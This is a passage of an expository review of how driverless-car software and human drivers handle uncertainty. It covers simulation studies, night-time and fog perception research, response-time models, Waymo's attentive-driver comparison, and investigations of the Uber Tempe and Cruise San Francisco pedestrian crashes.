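The hardest inputs to detect look like the training data but mean something different. A child in a cardboard-box costume may have much the same texture and outline as an ordinary box. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five methods in which none was best for every dataset and model. The network's highest class probability was the best overall, although this confidence score can be high on unfamiliar inputs.

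A model trained on both images and text did better, detecting subtle differences with more than 90% accuracy when researchers gave it the names of the unfamiliar classes. But developers who can name an object in advance could also collect pictures of it, so the method helps least with objects they didn't anticipate.

A detector can also respond to differences that don't matter. In an example from the review, a robot learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, but the change can make its network highly uncertain. If engineers make a detector less sensitive to such changes, it may miss subtle differences that do matter.

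Hodge and colleagues warn that even being right 99% of the time does not guarantee safety. False alarms are a large part of the problem. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that is right 99% of the time would raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one. Too many false alarms slow the system down and make its operators stop trusting it.

Speed is another obstacle. Very few of the reviewed papers report how long their methods take to run, and even fewer consider the worst-case run time. Hodge and colleagues judge dropout and ensembles inadequate for most safety-critical uses on a running system but suitable for testing before release.

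A network can also make errors on familiar inputs if it failed to learn that part of its training data. A method that only compares new images with the training images would not warn of these errors.

### Several futures for one pedestrian

A driving system may detect a woman at the kerb perfectly and still be unable to predict with certainty whether she will cross. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she will wait and a 30% chance that she will cross. A predictor that outputs only the most likely future predicts that she will wait, so the planner keeps its speed. A predictor that averages the two futures places her just inside the lane, where she will be in neither case. If the planner receives both futures and their probabilities, it can choose a speed that is safe either way.

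Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving*, model three sources of uncertainty in such predictions. The first two are aleatoric. Sensor noise and small variations in movement blur each predicted position, and choices, such as whether to turn or go straight, create separate possible futures. The third is epistemic, and they measure it by the disagreement within an ensemble.

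Shao and colleagues' predictor outputs several possible futures, each with a probability and its own spread. Researchers often train such predictors by correcting only the predicted future closest to what happened. Shao and colleagues instead corrected all of them in proportion to their probabilities, because a planner may be unable to identify the best prediction, and poor predictions among the others can make its plans worse. In simulated traffic, they found that modelling several kinds of uncertainty made planning more accurate and reliable.

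In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a car and 12 pedestrians together in simulation. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Each pedestrian had a random tendency to jaywalk (cross away from a crosswalk), and the car received no information about that tendency.

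The car reached its goal in 78% of 500 test runs and hit a pedestrian in 14%. A car with a simple rule to brake for anyone ahead hit someone in 35% of runs, because it could not steer around people.

Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but 62% of the trained car's collisions, so a jaywalker's crossing was about 11 times as likely as a crosswalk crossing to end in a collision. The car averaged 8.1 metres per second within 3 metres of a jaywalker, close to its maximum of 8.3, compared with 5.4 near people on crosswalks. On average, it began to brake 3.4 seconds after a jaywalker entered the road.

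Hidden intentions may not have caused most of the collisions. In another of the paper's tests, the collision rate was still 15% with no jaywalking at all, compared with 16% at the usual level. That is a difference of about five collisions in 500 runs, which could easily be chance. At the usual level, jaywalking affected where the collisions happened much more than how many there were. The rate rose to 18% when 30% of crossings were jaywalking and to 28% when half were.

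The car did not estimate its own uncertainty, so the simulation does not show whether doing so would have helped. Jaywalking was familiar, since it occurred throughout the training. The uncertainty about who would jaywalk was aleatoric, and a sensible response would be to drive more slowly near anyone who might step into the road.

### Leaving room for error

A planner can respond to uncertainty about an object's position by keeping farther from the object. In *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles by Quantifying Uncertainties*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave a planner a lidar detector's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about nearby vehicles. The planner accepts a path only if the probability of a collision stays below a set limit.

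Suppose the limit on the chance of a collision is 1% and a path passes 1 metre to the side of a parked van. If the estimate of the van's position has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of hitting the van is about 0.6% and the planner accepts the path. With a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, the chance is about 11%, and the car would have to leave a gap of almost 1.9 metres to meet the limit.

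In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, this system outperformed others that ignored the detector's uncertainty. But the limit on risk can't cover a van that the detector misses completely.

### Planning on unfamiliar roads

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues tested whether a planner could use disagreement among the models in an ensemble. They trained their planners in a CARLA town without roundabouts, hills or oddly angled turns, then tested them on all three.

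Each model in the ensemble scores possible paths by how likely an expert driver would be to take them. Suppose three models give path A scores of 9, 1 and 5, path B scores of 1, 9 and 5, and path C scores of 6, 6 and 5. A planner that used only the first model would choose A, even though the second model gives it a 1. A cautious planner ranks each path by its lowest score, so it chooses C, whose lowest score is 5.

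The table shows how often each planner reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation.

| Planner | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The planner that used the highest score also had an ensemble but used it most optimistically, and at roundabouts it did worse than a single model. The improvement therefore came from how the planner handled disagreement, not just from having more models. Even the most cautious planner failed in more than half of its roundabout runs. On odd turns and at roundabouts, the violation rates per kilometre were too imprecise to show a clear improvement.

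Filos and colleagues also tested whether disagreement gave advance warning of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds beforehand. The ensemble's disagreement was a useful warning sign, but the single model's score was not. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 54 metres in four seconds, slightly more than it needs to stop on a wet road.

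Another version requested a demonstration from an expert whenever the disagreement passed a threshold, and then trained on it. It succeeded more often with more demonstrations, although this kind of retraining can make a network lose what it learned earlier. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which could respond immediately, unlike a remote human assistant.

### A junction with a blocked view

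In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) measured both the collisions that caution prevented and the delay it caused. They simulated a 12-metre truck approaching a junction where obstacles hid the crossing traffic. They used reinforcement learning to train the truck's software to decide when to go, hold its speed or stop.

For each action, the software estimated a range of outcomes instead of only the average, and the width of that range measured aleatoric uncertainty. In the full version, disagreement among ten networks measured epistemic uncertainty. If either measure exceeded a set limit, the truck stopped before the junction, provided it still had room.

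In light traffic, a version trained to maximise its average reward drove through at full speed and crashed in 10.8% of runs. A standard version without uncertainty estimates did so in 10.7%. The first version's estimates included the chance of a collision, but its rewards made the risk worthwhile. A crossing earned 10 points, a collision lost 10, and both amounts shrank by 5% each second. On a rough calculation, driving fast was worth about 3.4 points on average, compared with about 2.9 for a slow approach with almost no collisions.

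Hoel and colleagues then trained the software to maximise the average of the worst half of its outcomes. Collisions fell to 0.1%, and the mean crossing time, including the 200-metre approach, rose from 15.8 to 24 seconds. Both versions estimated the risk, so the difference came from how much weight the training gave to bad outcomes.

In heavy traffic, they compared limits of different strictness:

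| Software | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no uncertainty estimates | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Both estimates, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Moderate aleatoric limit | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Strict aleatoric limit | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Moderate aleatoric limit and an epistemic limit | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The collision rate fell from 4.0% to 0.9% with almost no increase in crossing time. This improvement came from the different training method, since the truck was not yet stopping in response to uncertainty. A strict limit on aleatoric uncertainty eliminated the remaining collisions but more than doubled the crossing time. Combining a moderate aleatoric limit with an epistemic one also eliminated them, and the truck crossed 22 seconds faster than under the strict limit. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations were rare in training, so the networks still disagreed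 about them.

They also tested an ensemble that measured only epistemic uncertainty. In this test, the crossing cars drove at up to 25 metres per second, while the fastest in training had driven at 15. Without a limit on epistemic uncertainty, collisions increased considerably. With a strict limit, collisions stayed close to zero, but the truck more often failed to cross before the time ran out. No traffic followed the truck, so a needless stop only delayed the truck and could not cause a rear-end collision.

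### From simulators to commercial fleets

The collision results all come from simulators, and the rates don't carry over to real roads. In Hoel and colleagues' simulation, the crossing cars never braked for the truck, which made collisions more common. But the truck's software received the exact position and speed of every vehicle in view, whereas a real perception system would add errors. Aryan and colleagues present their 14% collision rate as a relative improvement under deliberately difficult conditions, not as a measure of absolute safety.

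The racing car is the only real vehicle in these experiments, and it encountered cones rather than pedestrians. None tested the software of a commercial driverless fleet, so they don't show how well such software estimates its own uncertainty. Waymo's requests for remote confirmation show only that its cars act on some uncertain detections.

To judge whether a commercial system knows when it is uncertain, researchers would need to know how many of its serious errors came with a warning and how many of its warnings were needless. They can't work out either figure from a fleet's crash rate, because that rate also depends on the sensors, the driving speed and the choice of roads.

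## Studies of human drivers facing the same uncertainty

Human drivers also have to act on poor information, for example when they see a dark shape at the roadside or a parked van that could be hiding a child. Researchers have measured how well they do this on closed roads, in simulators and in ordinary cars fitted with cameras.

### Recognising pedestrians at night

On a closed road circuit at night, ten drivers aged 21 to 34 and ten aged 60 to 75 responded as soon as they recognised a pedestrian walking in place on the shoulder. When the pedestrian wore black and the drivers used low beams and faced glare, they recognised the pedestrian only 5% of the time. Without glare, they recognised the pedestrian every time if the clothing had reflective markings arranged to show the movement of a walking body. Average recognition distances without glare ranged from 0 metres (older drivers, low beams,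 black clothing) to 220 metres (younger drivers, high beams, reflective markings).

A car at 30 miles per hour on a dry road needs about 26 metres to stop, so the drivers would have had plenty of room in the best case and none in the worst. They also knew they were looking for pedestrians, so ordinary drivers would probably do worse.

The Honda and Mazda systems failed in the IIHS track tests when the dummy wore similar markings. People have watched others walk all their lives, which may be why they can recognise a pedestrian from a few moving points of light. Machines can do better than people when the pedestrian wears black. The Subaru almost always avoided the dummy in black, while the older drivers on low beams didn't recognise a pedestrian in black until they reached the pedestrian. The tests differed too much for an exact comparison, but neither people nor machines did better with every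 kind of clothing.

A driver can also see something without knowing what it is. *Comparing a Timed Exposure Methodology to the Nighttime Recognition Responses* gives the example of a pedestrian standing sideways in an inadequate safety vest, whom a driver might mistake for a floating light. Eyesight matters too. Wood, Marszalek and colleagues (2012), in *Even moderate visual impairments degrade drivers' ability to see pedestrians at night*, tested 28 young adults with normal vision, blurred vision and simulated cataracts. Average acuity in all three conditions was 20/40 or better, enough for a driving licence in most US states.

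### How long a driver takes to respond

Green's influential 2000 estimates put a driver's response time at 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise intrusion. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), a Waymo study, Engström, Liu and colleagues argue that no fixed figure works, because response time depends on how quickly the danger develops. In earlier experiments in which the car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the initial time gap between the cars explained 88% of the variance.

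It is also hard to decide when to start measuring a driver's reaction time. If a car brakes as it approaches a red light, the driver behind expects it and may already be slowing down. The same brake lights on an empty motorway are a surprise. Engström and colleagues therefore measure from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected.

One measure of surprise is $-\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the probability the driver would have given the observation beforehand. An event with a 50% probability carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a 1% probability carries 6.6 bits. In the model, surprise accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and the driver then brakes or swerves. A lower threshold makes responses faster but also makes needless ones more common, as with a car's braking threshold.

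To apply the idea to real traffic, Engström and colleagues used recordings from SHRP 2, a US project that fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 people. Annotators marked the first surprising evidence in each event and the moment when it became conclusive, which they defined by how fast the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view. The time between the two is the *ramp-up time*, $R$. Across 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes, the best-fitting line for the response time in seconds was

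$$T \approx 0.63 + 0.47R$$

They then checked the formula against four simulator studies in which a vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly:

| Ramp-up time | Average response observed | Response predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The predictions are much better than a flat 1.25 seconds, though they were tested against only four averages. The formula also describes only attentive, alert drivers who responded, because the researchers left out some of the 60 events they examined. They excluded 14 in which the driver looked away, one with a drowsy driver and five in which the driver never responded.

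A pedestrian who steps out suddenly has a ramp-up time near zero. If the formula holds for pedestrians as well as for vehicles ahead, an attentive driver would respond in about 0.63 seconds. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, that driver would stop nearly 4 metres short instead of hitting the pedestrian. Much of the machine's advantage in that example therefore depends on assuming that the human takes 1.5 seconds to respond.

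A slow response can also be reasonable. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a "stimulus–wait–response" pattern when another vehicle approaches head-on. An oncoming car that has drifted across the line may well return to its lane, and a driver who immediately swerves into that lane could hit it.

### Speed in fog

Slowing down in poor visibility gives drivers more time to respond. For years, researchers thought that fog made drivers speed up without realising it, because lower contrast makes the scene appear to move more slowly. Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Foggy perception slows us down* that the earlier experiments had reduced contrast equally at every distance, as a misted windscreen does, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

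Ten experienced drivers were asked to hold target speeds of 40, 60 and 90 kilometres per hour in a simulator, with no speed display during the test. The table gives the average across the three targets.

| Visibility | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| Clear | 85.1 |
| Moderate fog | 77.3 |
| Severe fog | 70.9 |
| Moderate uniform loss of contrast | 93.6 |
| Severe uniform loss of contrast | 101.3 |

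The drivers slowed down in realistic fog and sped up when the whole scene lost contrast. In another experiment, Pretto and colleagues used an artificial "anti-fog" that hid near objects more than distant ones, and average speed rose from 67.9 to 104.4 kilometres per hour. The two sets of findings are compatible because whether drivers slow down or speed up depends on where the scene loses contrast.

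Real fog is still dangerous. Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, cites statistics suggesting that fog doubles the risk of an accident. According to *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm*, excessive speed and short following distances are more common in fog, and drivers may overestimate how far away things are.

Drivers who slow down in fog may still be going too fast to stop in time. At 70.9 kilometres per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 57 metres to stop. That is 18 metres less than at 85.1 kilometres per hour, but still farther than the driver can see if the fog hides everything beyond 50 metres. The experiments tested only how people perceive speed. Drivers tried to match a speed rather than choose a safe one, and the simulated road ran through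 bare grass with no pedestrians.

### Early caution and its lapses

Drivers can slow down for people they can't see. When a ball rolls out from behind a parked car, most drivers know that a child may follow it, and a stopped bus or a school gives a similar warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a child emerges from behind one parked car in 100,000, but from behind one in 20 after a ball has rolled out, which makes a child 5,000 times as likely. The uncertainty about any particular child remains aleatoric, and the driver copes with it by slowing down before a child appears.

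This ability doesn't help a driver who is drunk or looking at a phone. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counts 39,254 deaths on US roads that year, including 7,080 pedestrians. Crashes involving a driver over the alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre killed 11,904 people, or 30% of the total, and speeding-related crashes killed 11,288, or 29%. Some deaths are in both groups. Deaths in crashes affected by distraction fell by 75, or 2.3%, which implies a total of about 3,200.

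Total deaths have since fallen. CCJ's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* gives an estimated 36,640 for 2025, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 16,750 for the first half of 2026.

Fatigue is much harder to count because no roadside test measures it. NHTSA attributes 1–2% of deaths to drowsy driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024) used a statistical model built from in-depth crash investigations to estimate that 17.6% of fatal crashes involved a drowsy driver. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (2026), from GHSA, the association of US state road-safety offices, describes this as probably the best available estimate.

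A driverless system does not drink or fall asleep, and its designers can make it obey the speed limit. These figures are the strongest reason to expect fewer deaths with it than with the average driver. But drink or fatigue does not cause every crash involving a drunk or tired driver, so removing these conditions would not prevent all the deaths counted here.

### What the 94% figure measured

Advocates of automation have often claimed that human error causes 94% of crashes. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) reports that Elaine Chao, then the US transportation secretary, cited the figure on television in 2018. The figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), which summarises a survey of 5,470 crashes that investigators examined at the scene between 2005 and 2007.

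For each crash, the investigators normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact. It is often the last in a chain of failures. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and it was unknown in the other 2%. The summary warns against interpreting the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

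Suppose a driver rounds a bend too fast at dusk, the street lamp is broken, and the car hits someone crossing where there is no footpath. The investigators would probably record only the driver's speed as the cause, although a working lamp or a footpath might also have prevented the crash.

Other studies gave similar figures by using broad definitions. Stanford CIS (2013) lists a 1980 British study that reached 95% by counting driver error, pedestrian error and impairment together. Visual Expert quotes Shinar, who worked on an older US study of crash causes, as saying people often cite that study for the wrong reason. The study identified behaviour that would have prevented the crash had it been different, which is a much wider category than carelessness.

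Automation would not necessarily prevent those crashes, even if every one were entirely the driver's fault. Among the driver-related reasons, 41% were recognition errors, such as inattention or failing to look properly, and 33% were decision errors, such as misjudging a gap. A driverless car can also fail to recognise people or misjudge gaps. If driverless cars replaced every human driver, the share of crashes assigned to drivers would fall to zero even if the number of crashes doubled. The survey also includes only crashes, so it leaves out the times people noticed a danger and avoided it.

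### A simulated attentive driver

A more direct test puts a human and a machine in the same dangerous situation. Waymo built a reference model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") to represent a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in simulated versions of real fatal crashes. Waymo first released the study in 2022.

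The model's response time comes from the surprise-based method, extended to other kinds of conflict. It can respond by braking, with or without swerving left or right. Its deceleration builds up to 8.3 m/s², which is typical of human drivers in crashes and near-crashes.

Scanlon and colleagues requested records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the purpose of the work, reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other evidence. In these reconstructions, the researchers replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software wherever the vehicle and road were suitable, leaving out roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour.

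In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash. It avoided all 52 collisions because it did not run the red light or make whatever other mistake the person had made. In another 39, it replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's action. Another vehicle hit it from behind in three of these, and it avoided 20 without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. The remaining 16 required hard braking or swerving, and only these provide the comparison with the attentive driver:

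| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on conflicts avoided | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Intersection conflicts avoided | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| All conflicts avoided | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software's advantage came mainly from responding earlier. In three of the model's six collisions, all of which involved a vehicle turning left across its path, the model had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. But the software avoided only two more collisions than the model, and there was no difference for pedestrians.

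Waymo built both sides of the comparison, ran the simulations and wrote the paper. It can also make the standard stricter or looser by adjusting the constant in the response-time formula, which *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes as similar to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. The outside firm's reconstructions reduce the concern about bias but do not remove it.

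A more basic limitation is that the model takes over from Waymo's software at the last moment, at the software's speed and position, so the comparison covers only the emergency response. This helps the model when the software has already slowed down, but it doesn't account for a careful person who would have approached even more slowly. In one reconstruction, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit and Waymo's software at the limit. The model started at the higher speed and ended up with a slightly greater risk of serious injury than in the real crash. Waymo's estimate that an attentive driver would have hit a child in Santa Monica at 14 miles per hour raises the same question of whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

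The crashes also all began with human mistakes, so simulating them does not test the unusual errors a learned system might make, such as the Cruise robotaxi's false prediction that the Prius would turn. The simulations did include sensor noise and deliberately long processing delays, but left out most of the surrounding traffic.

### Average, attentive or expert

Drunk drivers considerably raise the death rate for the average driver. Excluding deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes would lower the 2024 US rate from 1.19 to about 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles, or slightly higher if those drivers' miles were also excluded. A system with a rate of 1.0 would therefore be safer than the average driver but probably more dangerous than the average sober one.

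No one meets the standard of the *attentive driver* on every trip. Scanlon and colleagues add that even someone who always responded with average skill would probably crash far less often than average, because real drivers are sometimes distracted or impaired.

An *expert* would also anticipate danger and slow down early enough to avoid an emergency. NIEON does not represent this skill, and Scanlon and colleagues suggest modeling it separately. Regulators have considered a "skilled and attentive human driver", but *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that the estimated chance that such a driver would prevent a collision depends strongly on the model used to represent the driver.

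The average driver is the natural comparison for total injuries over the same distance, if the driverless car replaces a typical mix of human driving. A robotaxi may replace much worse driving than average if its passenger would otherwise have driven drunk, or better driving if the passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian in plain view, an attentive driver is the more useful standard, because a crash rate cannot show what a person watching the road would have done.

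## Investigations of systems that misread what they sensed

An automated car records both what its sensors detected and how its software interpreted the data, so crash investigators can compare it in some detail with an attentive driver. In three well-documented cases, the sensors detected the hazard but the software misinterpreted the data. Glare or a blocked view played little or no part.

### A woman with a bicycle in Tempe

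On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The car hit and killed a woman at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk.

The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her after that:

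| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
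| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's likely goal from its class. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would travel along its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. The woman had been crossing the road for several seconds, but the software repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. If it had kept her positions, it could have projected her path without classifying her.

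A correct label would have helped only partly, because the software did not include jaywalking among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could still predict that a person would cross if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian and measured their speed.

The software placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it did not brake immediately because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking. The delay was meant to avoid sudden stops for false alarms and give the operator time to take over, but the system did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. By then, hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

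Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up (by 5 metres per second squared each second). On a rough calculation, braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car only from 39 to about 35 miles per hour. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the car would have hit her at about 23 miles per hour. To stop short of her within the original limits, it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, when the software still classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

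The uncertainty looks mainly epistemic. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. The result suggests that the sensor data contained enough information to recognise her in time, although Uber ran the test itself, on a crash it had already studied. Darkness may still have made her harder to classify, since she becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact.

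Uber's staff knew that pedestrians jaywalked, but the software did not account for it. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met jaywalkers and were trained to expect them. The software's label also changed several times in four seconds, which was a sign of uncertainty, but Uber had not programmed the car to slow down when that happened.

### The missing safeguards

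The Volvo had its own emergency braking for pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and there was no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

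The remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn and rarely checked the video from the cameras facing its operators. In the checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

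The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine. That verdict is reasonable for a test car with a supervisor, but the software would have failed with or without an operator. It had more than five seconds' notice of the pedestrian and did not start to slow for her until the last fifth of a second before impact.

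According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 metres away. That officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew where to look, while drivers in night-time experiments often recognised people in dark clothes very late. But street lights lit this road, and nothing blocked the view. At the car's speed, a driver who noticed the pedestrian 89 metres away, about 4.4 seconds before impact, could have stopped in time even if they took three seconds to respond.

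### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise set off from a traffic light alongside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

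Cruise (2024) filed the main evidence with a California regulator. The filing contains an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise paid for the work, and Stanford CIS notes that the technical part is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two documents into a single timeline, from which these events come:

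| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's point to a possible collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
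| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before hitting her and classified her correctly. The first failure was that the system used its predictions to check whether the pedestrian or the Nissan would get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they would collide with each other.

The robotaxi also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A planner that relies on the most likely prediction omits the margin for surprises that this law provides.

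In a public summary, Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable, but Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. Braking at that moment would have left no time to process her arrival, so the software would have had to respond to an earlier sign, such as the Nissan hitting her. The robotaxi started braking about half a second after she landed.

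Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and then 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. Adding those times overstates the warning a driver needs, because a braking car covers less ground than one at a steady speed. If braking 0.78 seconds before impact was soon enough, a driver who saw the Nissan hit her had about 2.1 seconds to respond, which a quick driver might have managed. Exponent is probably right about most drivers, especially since some would not have noticed the first collision.

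### Why the robotaxi moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated whether the contact was at the front, rear, left or right, and used that estimate to choose how to stop. The car's own body blocked the lidar's view of the area near the bumper, and the software no longer had an accurate position for the pedestrian, so it classified a frontal impact as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it started moving again 0.05 seconds after stopping.

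The lidar's blind spot made part of this uncertainty aleatoric. But a camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A system that had learned to recognise a trapped person could have used that image, so the more important failure was epistemic. Gansch and Adee might call some of the uncertainty ontological, because the categories "front", "rear", "left" and "right" leave out "underneath".

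The comparison with a human driver is much clearer here. Even Exponent, working for Cruise, concluded that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise's staff made the failure worse. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but nobody pointed it out. The company also left journalists with an incomplete account that emphasised the Nissan's role. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive regulators, but did not interview the regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

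### The minimal risk condition

The robotaxi pulled over to reach a *minimal risk condition*. This is the stable state, usually a stop, that a driverless system is designed to enter when it cannot continue safely. Because nobody on board can take over, the designers have to decide in advance how the vehicle should stop.

Cruise ranked malfunctions from 1 to 5. At the first two levels, a car could at least finish its trip. At level 3, it pulled over. At level 4, it slowed gradually while steering away from junctions and other dangerous places. At level 5, its main driving system had failed, and it stopped quickly in its lane.

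None of these options is always the safest. Stopping in the lane can cause a rear-end collision or block an ambulance, while pulling over requires the car to drive through a scene it may have misread. Koopman notes that a "minimal risk condition" requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. In San Francisco the crash had already happened, and the greatest danger was to the person under the car.

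The decision rule used earlier for braking also applies to whether a car should move after a collision. Suppose staying in the lane carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a rear-end crash with a loss of 100, for an expected loss of 0.1. If moving with someone underneath has a loss of 1,000, and moving otherwise has no loss, the car should move only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000. No sensible estimate would be that low after the car has hit a pedestrian who then disappeared from tracking.

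The software never recognised that the car was dragging a pedestrian. The car stopped because of a rule for mechanical problems. The pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, and the difference between the wheel speeds put the system into a higher malfunction level. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

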